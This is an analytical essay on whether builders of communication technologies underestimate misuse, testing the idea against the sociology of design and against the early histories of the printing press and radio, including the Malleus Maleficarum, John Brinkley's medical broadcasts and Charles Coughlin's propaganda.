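# The Idealized-User Assumption and the Record of Anticipating Technology Misuse

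## What the idealized-user assumption is and how to test it

The idealized-user assumption is the habit of designing and forecasting around the users one hopes for, while leaving out or underweighting people who want to do harm. The claim is that builders of communication technologies (printers, broadcasters, the engineers of the early internet, the founders of social platforms and the developers of AI systems) have this habit. These builders mostly cannot choose who uses their product. If they reason from the users they hope for, they should consistently underestimate how much fraud, harassment or propaganda will follow a launch.

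Misuse here means deliberately using a technology to harm others or break rules. Malfunctions and features that hurt someone by accident do not count.

The assumption could be false, or true only of some builders, even though it sounds plausible. The idea behind it comes from the sociology of technology, where researchers have studied since about 1990 how engineers imagine the users of their products. Most of that work has little to do with malicious use.

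### The user in the designer's head

Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist, spent eighteen months at a company that made microcomputers, mainly for schools, working as an assistant project manager while his colleagues developed a new range. In his chapter of Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), he describes the whole project as a struggle to "configure" the user, by which he means to define, enable and constrain that user. Staff defined the user in meetings and in stories about customers. They enabled and constrained the user through the machine's sockets, its manuals, and the labels on its case warning of electrocution and a void warranty.

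The company's usability trials show how this worked in practice. The testers wanted novices, but secrecy ruled out strangers, so all six subjects had some tie to the company, and one of them was Woolgar. The testers checked whether each subject could finish a task and was going about it as a real user would, and they prompted people who strayed ("Just do it as if you were doing it normally"). The trials did reveal a confusing diagram, but they could hardly show what someone with bad intentions would do, because the testers hadn't invited anyone like that and steered everybody back towards the behaviour they expected.

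Woolgar accepted that configuring users never fully succeeds. Some users will find "unexpected and uninvited uses", and insiders will then dismiss the behaviour as bizarre or as typical of mere users. Staff at the company traded "atrocity stories" about nasty things customers had done to the machines. So they did have an idea of a bad user, but it was someone who ignored instructions and opened the case, not someone who used a computer against another person.

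Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist, described how designers build such a picture into the object. They predict their future users' tastes, skills and motives, and design the technology around those predictions. Akrich called the result a "script", and the reading notes *Notes on "The De-scription of Technical Objects"* reproduce her definition. Like a film script, it assigns roles, some to people and some to the machine. The projected user is the one the designers had in mind, and problems start when real users take the projected user's place.

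Not all the cases in Akrich's chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992) support the idea that designers think too well of people. The designers of a solar lighting kit for poor countries expected users to run the battery flat, so they fitted a regulator that cut the current and chose nonstandard plugs to stop anyone from getting round it. In French Polynesia, these precautions annoyed ordinary users, who found the cut-offs arbitrary and rang the electrician whenever the television went dark in the evening. The electrician grew tired of the calls and wired in a fuse that let them bypass the regulator.

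Designers often use themselves as the model of the user. *Of robots and humans* (Fischer, Östlund and Peine, 2020) describes the distinction Akrich drew in later work between explicit and implicit techniques. Explicit techniques, such as market surveys and customer tests, get information from users. Implicit techniques rely on someone else's idea of the user, most commonly the designer's. Akrich called designers' reliance on their own idea of the user the "I-methodology".

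Amsterdam's Digital City, an online community that opened in January 1994, is the standard example. Its planners promised a system so friendly that even people who could not use a computer would take part. *Gendered User-Representations* (Rommes 2000) reports that in the first year nine per cent of members were women, and the typical member was a young, highly educated man. A team of six men and one woman, mostly hackers, then redesigned the interface. They spoke of their users as "everybody" or "other hackers", relied on their own tastes, and produced a graphical version that needed a fast modem and a colour monitor. *Configuring the User as Everybody* (Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra 2004) describes a similar outcome at New Topia, a commercial service that ran through the television set, which was also meant for everyone but mainly attracted young single men.

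This is good evidence that designers can be badly wrong about who their users are, but weaker evidence about misuse, because the people the Digital City's designers overlooked mostly stayed away rather than causing harm. The idealized-user assumption requires a further claim, that designers who consult themselves will also overlook people whose motives they do not share. That seems likely, but it depends on the designer. The Amsterdam hackers wanted a new interface partly because the old one had security problems, and a team of hackers may well imagine an intruder better than a team of civil servants would.

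*On Weaponised Design*, Cade Diehm's essay for the New Design Congress, argues that harm most often comes from poor trade-offs in which designers put the "ideal user" ahead of threat modelling, a structured account of who might attack a system and how. The essay's examples do not all fit this argument. In one, a Facebook feature showed a grieving father cheerful new-year graphics around pictures of his dead daughter, which was thoughtless but involved no misuse. In another, Twitter stopped telling people in 2017 when someone added them to a list. Its designers had abusive users in mind and meant the change to reduce harassment, but they misjudged how it could be abused. Users pointed out at once that harassers could now compile lists of targets unseen, and Twitter reversed the change within hours.

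### Who shapes the designer

In Woolgar's account, designers have most of the power. Mackay, Carne and colleagues objected to this in *Reconfiguring the user* (2000), after studying Rapid Application Development, a way of building software that involves users throughout. They agreed that designers configure users, but argued that users and designers' employers also configure designers, and that the line between user and designer shifts.

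This objection matters a good deal for misuse, because anyone who infers a designer's beliefs from the finished product will miss the constraints the designer worked under. A product that looks naively designed may come from a worried engineer whose manager set the deadline. In Woolgar's own trials, for example, the testers knew that insiders were poor stand-ins for novices but used them because the company wanted secrecy.

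In *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology*, Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams attribute the disagreement to differences in method. Woolgar watched part of the design stage and listened to designers talk about an imagined user. Mackay and colleagues also followed the software into use, so they saw users influencing designers. Technologies take shape in many places over years or decades, whereas a laboratory ethnography typically lasts a few months.

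Later research has also complicated the I-methodology. In *User Representations as a Design Resource*, Savolainen and Hyysalo followed a maker of industrial machinery whose top management, again for secrecy, barred a design team from contact with outside users. The team relied on colleagues who had previously worked for customers, earlier user studies, regulations, competitors' products and their own experience, and the device got very good reviews in final testing. Savolainen and Hyysalo also cite an earlier literature survey that counted more than thirty types of source for designers' pictures of users. A team can therefore know its ordinary users well without meeting them. The study did not examine whether the same sources would reveal a hostile user.

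### Merton's causes

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked more generally why deliberate actions have consequences that nobody anticipated, and he gave five causes. People may be ignorant of what they need to know. They may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again, or expecting something because they hope for it. They may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. They may feel bound by their basic values to act whatever the consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change people's behaviour so that it doesn't come true.

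The idealized-user assumption is mainly a case of what Merton called error, specifically the kind in which hope replaces an estimate. It also covers part of his categories of immediate interest and basic values. A founder who wants growth so badly that he never asks what a stalker would do with the product is making the assumption. So is a believer in free expression who never considers who will be speaking. If either of them foresees the harm and launches anyway, the assumption no longer explains it. Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, which excludes harm that was foreseen. The looser phrase "unintended consequences" blurs this difference, and Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that people use it to dismiss ethical concerns.

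Ignorance is mostly not an example of the idealized-user assumption, because a designer who could not have known about a misuse was not idealizing anyone. Self-defeating predictions are not examples either, but they make the evidence harder to interpret. If a warning leads a company to build defences that work, the harm never happens and the warning looks mistaken.

### Four ways a forecast can go wrong

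Misuse that appears after a launch falls into one of three types. Unforeseen misuse is a kind that nobody responsible for the technology had listed before release. Underestimated misuse was on the list, but the people responsible expected it to be much rarer than it was. Accepted misuse is misuse that they foresaw and allowed for the sake of growth, revenue, speed or principle. A false alarm is a predicted misuse that did not appear by the stated time, or appeared on a much smaller scale than predicted.

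If builders assume idealized users, they should often fail to foresee misuse or underestimate it. When a builder foresaw misuse and accepted it, that is evidence against the assumption, at least in that case. False alarms are evidence about the general claim, because if forecasters overpredict misuse about as often as they underpredict it, then misuse is simply hard to forecast and there is no bias to explain. It also matters who raised the false alarms, since builders may underestimate misuse while their critics overestimate it.

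Accepted misuse is hard to distinguish from underestimated misuse. A company may release a feature knowing that some people will abuse it, expect a few hundred cases and get a hundred thousand. It accepted the first few hundred, but only a written estimate from before the launch could show whether it would have accepted the rest, and such estimates are scarce.

### The arithmetic of rare misusers

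Underestimation does not require a foolish picture of the typical user. Take a hypothetical tool with 100 million weekly users, of whom 1 in 10,000 misuses it, producing 50 harmful outputs a week:

harmful outputs per week = users × share who misuse × outputs per misuser

= 100,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 50 = 500,000

Ten thousand people misuse the tool. The designers' picture of the user is right for 99.99 per cent of users, but the tool produces half a million harmful outputs every week.

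Ordinary testing would not warn the designers. At the same rate of misuse, one user in 10,000, a trial with six subjects, the size of Woolgar's, has about a 0.06 per cent chance of including a misuser. A panel of 1,000 has a chance of about 10 per cent, and more than a third of pilots with 10,000 users would include none. The designers would need roughly 30,000 randomly chosen users for a 95 per cent chance of including one, and that person would also have to misbehave while someone was watching.

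The result also depends heavily on the misuse rate, which nobody knows before launch. If the designers had guessed 1 in 100,000, they would have expected 50,000 harmful outputs and been wrong by a factor of ten, even though both rates could be described as "hardly anyone".

The same figures can also show that a critic was wrong. Suppose each user produces 20 outputs a week, or 2 billion in all, so that 1 in 4,000 is harmful. A critic who predicted that people would use the tool mainly for harm was badly mistaken, even though a prediction of hundreds of thousands of harmful outputs a week would have been right. A forecast of "widespread" misuse, with no further detail, could mean either.

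### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with a dated statement made before launch, ideally one that names the kind of misuse, its scale and when it should appear. Later recollections are inadequate evidence because people who know how events turned out find it hard to recover how uncertain they once looked. Beliefs that a critic infers from the outcome are also inadequate. Diehm, discussing the 2014 theft of celebrities' intimate photographs from Apple's servers, writes that "one can assume" the designers held a puritan view of what people photograph. That may be true, but because the theft is consistent with either explanation, the designers may equally have discussed the risk and lost the argument.

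Funding proposals and launch speeches describe hoped-for users because they are meant to win support. The Digital City's promise to serve people who could not use a computer, for example, comes from a project proposal. If such a document does not mention misuse, that is weak evidence that its writers had not thought about it. An internal risk memo would be much better evidence.

The test then needs a record of what followed, preferably one that does not depend on scandal. Akrich gives an example from the Ivory Coast, where the electricity company compared the power it supplied with the power it billed. In Abobo, a suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers, the billed share fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in a single year. This comparison measured the unbilled power without anyone having to identify who was responsible, but it did not separate illicit connections from corrupt employees or a trade in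 meters. Few communication technologies have a comparable measure, so researchers usually rely on news reports, complaints and court cases, which increase with public attention as well as with harm.

Finally, the test has to count wrong warnings as well as missed harms. Imagine that critics of a new medium issue 100 warnings and 10 come true. A history of only those 10 would show builders ignoring good advice every time, even though the builders did not know which 10 would come true. Choosing only notorious cases creates this distortion even when each case is accurate. A researcher can avoid it by picking the technologies, or the set of predictions, before looking at how they turned out. Some cases will still be doubtful. If a predicted harm didn't happen, the risk may never have been real, or the warning may have prompted someone to prevent it. To tell which, a researcher has to find out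 what people did after they heard the warning.

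## What early printers and churchmen expected of the press

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450 and left no statement of what he hoped or feared people would do with it. Eisenstein (1968), in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, thought it so hard to establish what happened in the Mainz workshop that she began her account with the later spread of presses across Europe. Since no forecast survives from before the press was introduced, historians have to work from prefaces, churchmen's endorsements, complaints, and what printers chose to print first.

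One of the first uses of the press was to produce church paperwork in bulk. The first dated pieces of printing are indulgences, documents in which the Church remitted penalties for sin, often in return for money. The earliest known piece of English printing is also an indulgence, which William Caxton printed for an abbot in 1476.

### A holy art

Churchmen mostly liked printing. Eisenstein (2011), in *Divine Art, Infernal Machine*, found little evidence that anyone rejected it outright. She thought the stories of hostile monks, sabotage by profiteers and scribes put out of work "seem to be baseless", according to the reading notes in Whiki's *Eisenstein 2011*. Local variations in prayer and service books had long troubled the clergy, and print promised them a standard liturgy. Hostile views were "quite muted at first".

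Critics of printing may have been more common than the surviving record suggests. Eisenstein points out that they were at a disadvantage because printing's supporters controlled the most powerful means of publicity. Anyone who objected to printing on principle had to circulate the objection by hand.

*The war against printing*, an essay by the historian Alexander Lee in Engelsberg Ideas, collects examples of lavish praise for the press. In 1468 the bishop Giovanni Andrea Bussi called printing a "holy art" and remarked that even the poorest could now build a library. The Franciscan friar Bernardino da Feltre thought God had shed so much light through print that nobody had an excuse for sin any more. The user they imagined was a poor but earnest reader who would buy good books and become a better person.

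It is hard to tell how far Bussi believed this. He edited classical texts for a press in Rome and wrote its prefaces, so he was advertising. He addressed some of the prefaces to Pope Paul II, who, as Bussi admitted, did not bother to read them. Like the Digital City's funding proposal, the prefaces show which users Bussi wanted to talk about, but not whether he had thought about any others.

Some printers had particular readers in mind. Aldus Manutius began publishing pocket-sized classics in Venice in 1501. In his dedications, he told one politician to read them when he was free from his duties and suggested that a military captain take them on campaign. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, pairs these dedications with a 1516 letter in which the scholar Heinrich Glarean reported that people too ignorant to understand the books were eagerly buying them. The books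 reached a wider public than Aldus had addressed, but this harmed no one.

Printers also overestimated the demand for learning. In some regions they produced more scholarly books than they could sell and bore the losses themselves. Eisenstein mentions an Augsburg firm that printed 36,000 books when the town had half that many inhabitants. Poor distribution explains much of the glut, but printers who expected too many people to want Latin scholarship were also basing their forecasts on the customers they hoped to have. This is the clearest sign of that habit in the early trade.

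### The first objections

Niccolò Perotti, an archbishop and classical scholar, made the first known call for press censorship. He had thought printing an immense benefit until he saw Bussi's 1470 edition of Pliny's *Natural History*. It was full of errors, and Perotti realised that men with little learning could now publish whatever they liked in hundreds of copies. He proposed that the pope appoint a competent scholar to supervise texts printed in Rome. History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship* quotes the historian Martin Davies, who says Perotti had himself in mind for the job.

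Historians have dated Perotti's letter from 1470 to 1473. *The First Call for Press Censorship* (1988), by John Monfasani, places it early in that range and stresses that it had "absolutely nothing at all to do with religion, morals, or politics". His scheme was never adopted. In 1473 Perotti edited Pliny for the same printers, and a rival then accused him of ruining the text in 275 places.

Perotti's warning was sound. A printer in Bologna issued a wildly inaccurate edition of Ovid in 1471, and because it was the first edition, readers preferred it to a far better one that appeared in Rome a few months later. But Perotti had foreseen a quality problem caused by careless editing rather than misuse of the press, since nobody in his account meant any harm.

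Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, accused printers of doing harm in a polemic addressed to Venice's ruler, Doge Nicolò Marcello, sometime between August 1473 and December 1474. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* gives a full translation. Filippo complained that printers were flooding the market with sexually suggestive books, so cheap that anyone could buy them, and that young girls were reading Ovid "to learn sinfulness". Uneducated men could turn themselves into doctors in three years, he said, while honest scribes starved. He begged Marcello to suppress the presses. He was also presenting Marcello with his own handwritten book of saints' lives, for which he hoped to be rewarded.

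The Doge ignored Filippo, whose predictions had mixed success. His complaint about obscenity looks exaggerated, since Venetian printers had so far issued mainly tame classical authors, with Ovid as a possible exception. He was right that printers undercut scribes, but customers were still commissioning manuscripts decades later. Engelsberg Ideas reports his best prediction, that crude Italian Bibles would encourage ignorant people to interpret scripture for themselves, which is roughly what alarmed the Church fifty years later. This prediction isn't in his address to Marcello, so it probably comes from a poem he wrote about twenty years after the address, when he had much more printing to judge by.

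### From complaints to licences

Governments and bishops acted when print threatened their authority. In 1478 the town fathers of Cologne sued to stop distribution of a printed book that challenged them. A year later Pope Sixtus IV authorised the University of Cologne, at its request, to police almost every aspect of printing. In January 1486 Archbishop Berthold of Mainz, Gutenberg's city, introduced censorship to guard against impure literature, according to New Advent, a Catholic reference site.

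The papacy then issued general rules. In November 1487 Innocent VIII issued the first papal bull on printing, a decree against printers of condemned books, and had it printed in Rome. In 1501 Alexander VI confirmed that printers needed the Church's permission to publish. He singled out four German archbishoprics, including Cologne and Mainz, and threatened offenders with excommunication, according to History of Information's *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship*.

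The Fifth Lateran Council's *On printing books*, which Leo X issued in May 1515, is the fullest statement of what the Church feared from the press. Leo first acknowledged that printing made books cheap and scholarship easier, and that it helped the Church train men to convert unbelievers. But he had received complaints about books that contained errors of faith, corrupted readers' morals or attacked the reputations of prominent people. To keep a "healthy discovery" from "being misused for the opposite purposes", he required a bishop or his delegate, together with the local inquisitor, to examine every book before publication. A printer who disobeyed would have his books burned, pay a hundred ducats, be barred from printing for a year and be excommunicated.

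Leo wrote that he feared daily that greater scandals were developing. Martin Luther's protest began in 1517, so from Rome's point of view the forecast was very accurate. But it came after printers had been at work for about 65 years, and Leo was extrapolating from books already on sale. His warning did not prevent the harm he feared. The rules caused confusion outside Rome, where, according to Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *May 4*, one inquisitor might accept a book that another condemned.

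### The book the censors approved

In the winter of 1486–87, Peter Drach, a printer in Speyer, began selling the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), a guide to identifying, trying and executing witches. His business records show that he was sending out copies by February 1487, and probably in December 1486.

Its main author was Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor also known as Institoris. In 1485 he had put women on trial for witchcraft in Innsbruck. He questioned one of them, Helena Scheuberin, so closely about her sexual history that the local bishop's representatives objected. The court released the suspects, and the bishop eventually ordered Kramer out of the diocese. *The Malleus Maleficarum and the construction of witchcraft* (Broedel, 2003) describes the *Malleus* as Kramer's answer to this humiliation.

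Kramer wanted rulers and courts to act on the *Malleus Maleficarum*. Mackay, in *The Hammer of Witches*, shows that Kramer wrote the third part for ecclesiastical and secular judges. He added Innocent VIII's 1484 bull backing his inquisitions, and in May 1487 he obtained the approval of Cologne's theology faculty. Broedel adds that the book came to include letters of protection from Maximilian I, the future emperor. Kramer also gave the city of Nuremberg trial instructions in Latin, with a German version for judges who could not read Latin.

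The nineteenth-century historian Joseph Hansen suspected irregularities in the Cologne approval. Mackay finds the case weak, partly because its evidence comes from the document itself, and a forger would be unlikely to record his own irregularities. If the approval is genuine, it came from a faculty of the same university that the pope had asked eight years earlier to police the press.

After the first edition of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, printers produced thirteen more by 1520 and another fifteen between 1574 and 1620. Broedel counts eight editions by 1500, five more by 1520 and sixteen between 1576 and 1670. Standard Ebooks' *A Note Upon the Bibliography of the Malleus Maleficarum* notes that many early editions carry no date or place, so the counts are unlikely to agree exactly. Both give about thirty editions, with a gap of half a century between the two waves. Broedel cites an estimate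 of 30,000 to 50,000 copies for the later wave alone. Courts across Europe executed about 45,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750, and cities tended to take up the trials after such manuals were printed.

Neither Filippo's polemic nor Leo's decree mentions anything like this danger. Both men worried about books that broke the Church's rules, whereas Kramer's book urged people to enforce those rules.

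### Whose misuse?

The *Malleus* fits the modern definition of misuse, since Kramer used the press to get people killed for an impossible crime, but hardly anyone in 1487 would have described it that way. Some people did oppose him. Scheuberin told him that he preached nothing but heresy, and Kramer wrote the book partly to refute priests who denied that witchcraft was real. But the churchmen who stopped the Innsbruck trial believed in witches, as he did. They objected to his methods in court, and there is no sign that they thought printing a manual was an abuse of the press.

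The Cologne theologians reviewed Kramer's book and passed it because they shared his values. The idealized-user assumption does not describe this failure, since the theologians did not have too high an opinion of people in general. Their Church expected heretics to exploit printing, and they had a procedure for catching dangerous books. A more suspicious view of users would not have helped, because it would probably have made them more suspicious of witches.

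For similar reasons, contemporaries disagreed about whether polemic was a misuse of the press. Sixtus IV, who had authorised the policing of printers in Cologne, was using print for propaganda by the late 1470s. The National Catholic Reporter, discussing Margaret Meserve's history *Papal Bull*, describes a pamphlet battle between Rome and Florence. Rome later regarded Protestant polemic as the worst misuse of the press, while Protestants believed God had provided the press for that purpose. Whiki quotes Eisenstein as saying that after Luther, people celebrated printing as a sign that the Antichrist, "whether Turk or pope", would fall.

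Indulgences were a legitimate product, but some churchmen came to find them embarrassing. Archbishop Berthold, who censored impure literature in Mainz, also disliked the improprieties of the preachers who promoted indulgences. Around 1500, while Berthold was still archbishop, Gutenberg's former associate Peter Schöffer printed a summary of indulgences for supporters of a crusade, which survives in Columbia University Libraries' *Wild Boar in the Vineyard*. Berthold complained to Rome about how people sold indulgences but did not blame the press for multiplying them.

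Erotica is the most likely example of what contemporaries would have called misuse, but the evidence that it sold well in the first decades of printing is thin. Much of that evidence comes from Filippo, who had a livelihood to protect. The Venetian Senate did ban or burn some works for indecency.

It is uncertain how much thought the printers gave to any of this. A press was a risky business because the printer paid for paper and labour before he knew whether a book would sell. Roughly a hundred printing houses were active in Venice up to 1490, and only ten of them survived to the end of the century. Primary Sources on Copyright describes a city government that left the trade alone and a "thoroughly capitalistic" market. A printer in that position needed buyers and had little reason to consider what sort of people they were.

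He also chose what to print, so he had a fair idea of what each book was for. If he sold an obscene book after complaints like Filippo's, "accepted misuse" describes his conduct better than a failure of imagination does. This is still a guess about his beliefs, based on his stock. The idealized reader appears mainly in praise by men like Bussi and in Aldus's dedications, which were also advertisements.

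## The audiences that broadcasters expected

Hardly any forecasts by early printers survive, but promoters of wireless gave theirs in interviews. In October 1912 Guglielmo Marconi, who had built the first practical system of wireless telegraphy in the 1890s, predicted that the wireless era "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous" (Narodny, 1912, *Marconi's Plans for the World*). The First World War broke out less than two years later, and both sides used wireless in it.

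In the full interview, Marconi talked mainly about sending electric power without wires. He thought that within two generations governments would own giant generating stations and beam out energy for factories, lighting, heating and even fertilising fields. He expected the big private corporations to disappear and a "semi-socialistic" state to follow. He never explained how this would end war, and he mentioned military purposes as one possible use of the waves. He did anticipate that anyone with a receiver might try to steal the energy, so he proposed tuning the waves to registered receivers and giving every customer a meter.

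He knew that existing wireless could be misused. According to GG Archives' *Marconi & the Titanic*, he had called a few months earlier for stricter laws on the messages amateurs sent. But in October he idealized the governments that would own the power stations.

### Boys on the air

Marconi's first customers were steamship companies and newspapers. *Inventing American Broadcasting, 1899-1922* (Douglas, 1987) describes how Marconi set out to compete with the cable companies by carrying messages between a known sender and a known receiver. He did not plan for hobbyists. Soon after his first demonstrations, newspapers had predicted that Americans would one day talk to each other through their own sets, but the equipment was expensive until a cheap crystal receiver appeared in 1906. Boys then wound tuning coils on oatmeal boxes, made aerials from umbrella ribs and stole telephones from public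 booths to use as headphones. By 1910 naval and commercial stations made up only 15 or 20 per cent of all stations.

Hugo Gernsback, who sold these boys their parts, told parents that wireless would keep their sons at home and away from "questionable resorts". From home, some of the boys pretended to be naval officers and sent ships on invented missions. Others falsely reported sinkings, and the navy searched for hours for vessels that were already in port. In January 1910 the liner *Bremen* asked the Nantucket lightship for its position and the weather, and got false answers to both. The New York Times reported that the lightship had sunk a week earlier and that amateurs had replied in its place.

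Nobody could trace a sender, so it is hard to say how common this was. Much of the trouble was congestion, because beginners chatted about homework and baseball scores on the same wavelengths as everyone else. Professionals jammed each other too. In November 1909 an operator for the company United Wireless told the operator of a government cutter that he was going to drown out its official message, and then did so. The navy wanted control of the airwaves and blamed amateurs for failures of its own. Lieutenant Stanford Hooper, whom the navy assigned to study its use of wireless, reported that about a third of its operators "are not operators". He later recalled that they sent more personal messages than official ones.

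The press agreed that most amateurs behaved well, but by 1912 the New York Times put their number at several hundred thousand, so even a small share of pranksters was a problem.

After the *Titanic* struck an iceberg in April 1912, newspapers received word that all the passengers were safe and the ship was being towed to Halifax. In fact it had sunk, and more than 1,500 people had died. Editors blamed amateurs for the false message, which turned the public against them, and one journal wanted the culprit in federal prison. The message was probably a mistake rather than a hoax. The captain of the *Titanic*'s sister ship suggested that an unskilled listener had combined two real messages, one asking whether all the passengers were safe and another about a steamship towing an oil tank to Halifax.

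Congress passed the Radio Act that August. Operators now needed a licence, and amateurs could transmit only on wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which engineers then thought useless, though they could still listen to anything. Fines could reach $500 for malicious interference and $2,500 for a false distress call. Legislators had been considering similar bills since 1910, when the danger they hoped to prevent was already occurring. That year, a House report warned that unregulated wireless might end in disaster, and a committee compared licensing amateurs to licensing boys with revolvers.

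The law dealt with people who sent messages to ships and to each other. According to Kirkpatrick's summary of the usual history, lawmakers did not foresee how many new users wireless would attract or what those users would do with it.

### Hoover's polite advertiser

By early 1922 Americans owned at least 600,000 receiving sets, up from fewer than 50,000 a year earlier, and most of the new listeners had no interest in transmitting. In February Herbert Hoover, who oversaw radio as secretary of commerce, told a conference of broadcasters, manufacturers, amateurs and officials that it was "inconceivable" to let such an opportunity for news, education and entertainment be "drowned in advertising chatter".

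Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922) recommends that direct advertising be "absolutely prohibited" and that sponsors be allowed only to give their names. The delegates said that wavelengths were scarce and that advertising might take them from more useful services. Their recommendations on licences cover congestion and public interest at length but do not mention fraud or propaganda.

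Hoover expected listeners to keep advertisers in check. Dempsey's *The American System* quotes his 1924 prediction that if advertising overwhelmed radio, the audience would "disappear in disgust". The audience stayed, and many listeners didn't object to the advertising. When the radio manufacturer Atwater Kent surveyed 5,000 listeners in 1925, 80 per cent replied, and only about a quarter of those who replied thought there was too much advertising. By 1930 radio advertising was bringing in $100 million. In *Radio Gets A Policeman*, Hoover looked back and called it a "foolish thought" that an advertiser would say who was paying for the programme, stay quiet until the end and then briefly mention his goods.

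Hoover objected to selling soap on the radio largely as a matter of taste, and it was not misuse. His idealized users were the broadcasters. The 1912 law gave him little authority, so he ran the airwaves for several years on voluntary agreements. Congressmen told him that the system was working and asked why he wanted a new law. Aimee Semple McPherson, a Los Angeles evangelist, let her station drift across wavelengths, and when an inspector sealed it she telegraphed Hoover to call off his "minions of Satan". Then a Chicago station took a wavelength nobody had assigned to it and won in court. A single station had shown that the agreements were unenforceable, and in 1927 Congress created a Federal Radio Commission with power to refuse licences.

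### The doctor who answered letters

On 20 September 1923, nineteen months after the speech about advertising chatter, Hoover's department licensed station KFKB in Milford, Kansas, to the hospital of John Brinkley. Brinkley had a degree from a diploma mill and, according to Plains Humanities, made his name by implanting goat glands in elderly men to rejuvenate them. A federal court had ruled earlier that year that the secretary could not refuse an applicant a licence.

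Brinkley advertised the operation on air and later started a programme called the Medical Question Box. Listeners wrote in with their symptoms, and he diagnosed them from their letters and prescribed numbered remedies. Time printed a sample in which he told a woman with spots before her eyes, dizzy spells and constipation to buy prescriptions 66 and 74 at a named drugstore, for $5 and $7. An admiring profile in Radio Digest (1930) reported that he received about 3,000 letters a day.

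Hoover had worried that listeners would tire of salesmen and switch off, but he seems not to have considered a salesman they trusted. Listeners tuned in for Brinkley's sales talk and his patients were grateful, so the risk of disgusting his audience could not restrain him. The surviving evidence suggests that nobody foresaw this misuse, although newspapers had carried advertisements for quack remedies for decades and anyone could have asked how a quack would use radio.

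The Federal Radio Commission refused to renew KFKB's licence in 1930, and an appeal court upheld the refusal the following year. As Radio Doings reported, the judges said that broadcasting "should not be a mere adjunct of a particular business", and denied that the commission had censored anyone. Kansas took away Brinkley's medical licence on 17 September 1930, according to *Brinkley v. Hassig*. Within weeks he was running for governor as a write-in candidate, and won nearly 30 per cent of the counted vote. He then moved his broadcasts to a much more powerful station just across the Mexican border, beyond the commission's reach. Hoover, by then president, congratulated the industry in 1930 on "the wholesome character of programs".

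Licensing did get Brinkley, a quack, off the American air after seven years. But the commission could also use it to silence critics, and the courts hardly restrained the commission. The Federal Judicial Center cites a radio expert who in 1938 called the chance of winning an appeal "infinitesimal"; the court had set aside the commission's findings only once in seven years. Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher, lost his station in 1931. He had abused Catholics and Jews on air and had also accused city officials of corruption.

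### Early warnings of propaganda

Many people expected radio to improve politics. Radio World's *It Is the Patriotic Duty of All Citizens to Have a Radio* (1924) bases its argument on the claim that broadcasting helps voters know the candidates. Others had just lived through the propaganda of the First World War and were less optimistic. In 1923 a British government committee under Sir Frederick Sykes concluded that the state had to keep control of broadcasting because of its great potential power over public opinion. In 1926 Luther Johnson, a Texas congressman, warned that American politics would be largely at the mercy of whoever operated the stations, and that anyone who disagreed with them would suffer for it.

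Hoover shared some of these fears. He said in 1924 that it would be most unfortunate if broadcasting fell under the control of any single corporation, individual or combination. He was equally afraid of the government, and in 1922 he rejected a magazine editor's plan for an official committee to raise programme standards because he thought it would lead towards censorship. He also refused to charge listeners a British-style licence fee, partly because he doubted that anyone could collect it, so advertising was left to pay for the stations.

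Charles Coughlin used the American system in a way that neither Hoover nor Johnson had described. A Catholic priest in a Detroit suburb, he began broadcasting sermons and talks for children in 1926. He turned to politics during the Depression, and CBS, uneasy about his attacks on bankers and the government, dropped him in 1931. Coughlin then used listeners' donations to buy time on independent stations and assembled his own network. At his peak he had millions of listeners. He supported Franklin Roosevelt, then broke with him, and by 1938 was broadcasting antisemitic propaganda. That November, days after the Kristallnacht pogrom in Germany, he told his audience that Nazism was a defence against communism and blamed Jews for communism.

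Johnson had been right about the danger of demagoguery but had expected it to come from station owners, whereas Coughlin bought his airtime. Stations sold time to anyone who could pay, on the assumption that buyers would be merchants, who generally want to offend nobody. A careful check in 1926 would probably not have stopped Coughlin, since he was then a parish priest teaching children about religion. In 1939 the industry's own trade group, the National Association of Broadcasters, adopted a code under which stations would stop selling time for controversial subjects, and by the end of 1940 Coughlin was off the air.

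### Reith's pupils and the people's receiver

In Britain, the largest makers of radio sets jointly founded the British Broadcasting Company in 1922, and the company received a monopoly. Listeners paid ten shillings a year for a licence, and the BBC carried no advertising. Aspects of History's *Reith of the BBC* points out that the company's shareholders mainly wanted to sell sets, so the obvious course was to broadcast whatever was popular.

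John Reith, the BBC's first head, set out his plan for it in *Broadcast over Britain* (1924), which is excerpted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. People usually sum up the plan as to inform, educate and entertain. The BBC would carry the best of human knowledge into as many homes as possible and keep out anything hurtful. Listeners would hear the facts and make up their own minds on matters that others had previously interpreted for them. He answered the complaint that he gave people what they needed instead of what they wanted by saying that "few know what they want, and very few what they need".

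Reith imagined the listener as a pupil with room to improve. Someone like Brinkley or Coughlin could not have bought airtime on the BBC, but the system depended heavily on who chose the programmes. During the General Strike of May 1926, some ministers wanted to commandeer the BBC. Reith kept it nominally independent, but he barred the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, from the air and delayed an appeal for compromise from the Archbishop of Canterbury. He wrote in his diary that the government knew it could trust the BBC not to be really impartial. Because he understood what he was conceding, this is closer to accepted misuse than to a failure of foresight, if it counts as misuse at all.

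Germany's broadcasters also started with high-minded rules. The governments of the 1920s required stations to stay out of party politics and appointed boards to supervise them. In 1932 Franz von Papen's government nationalised the remaining private shares. So after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, gained control of a centralised state system without having to seize stations from private owners. The system's designers had planned for partisan broadcasters and had relied on the state to restrain them.

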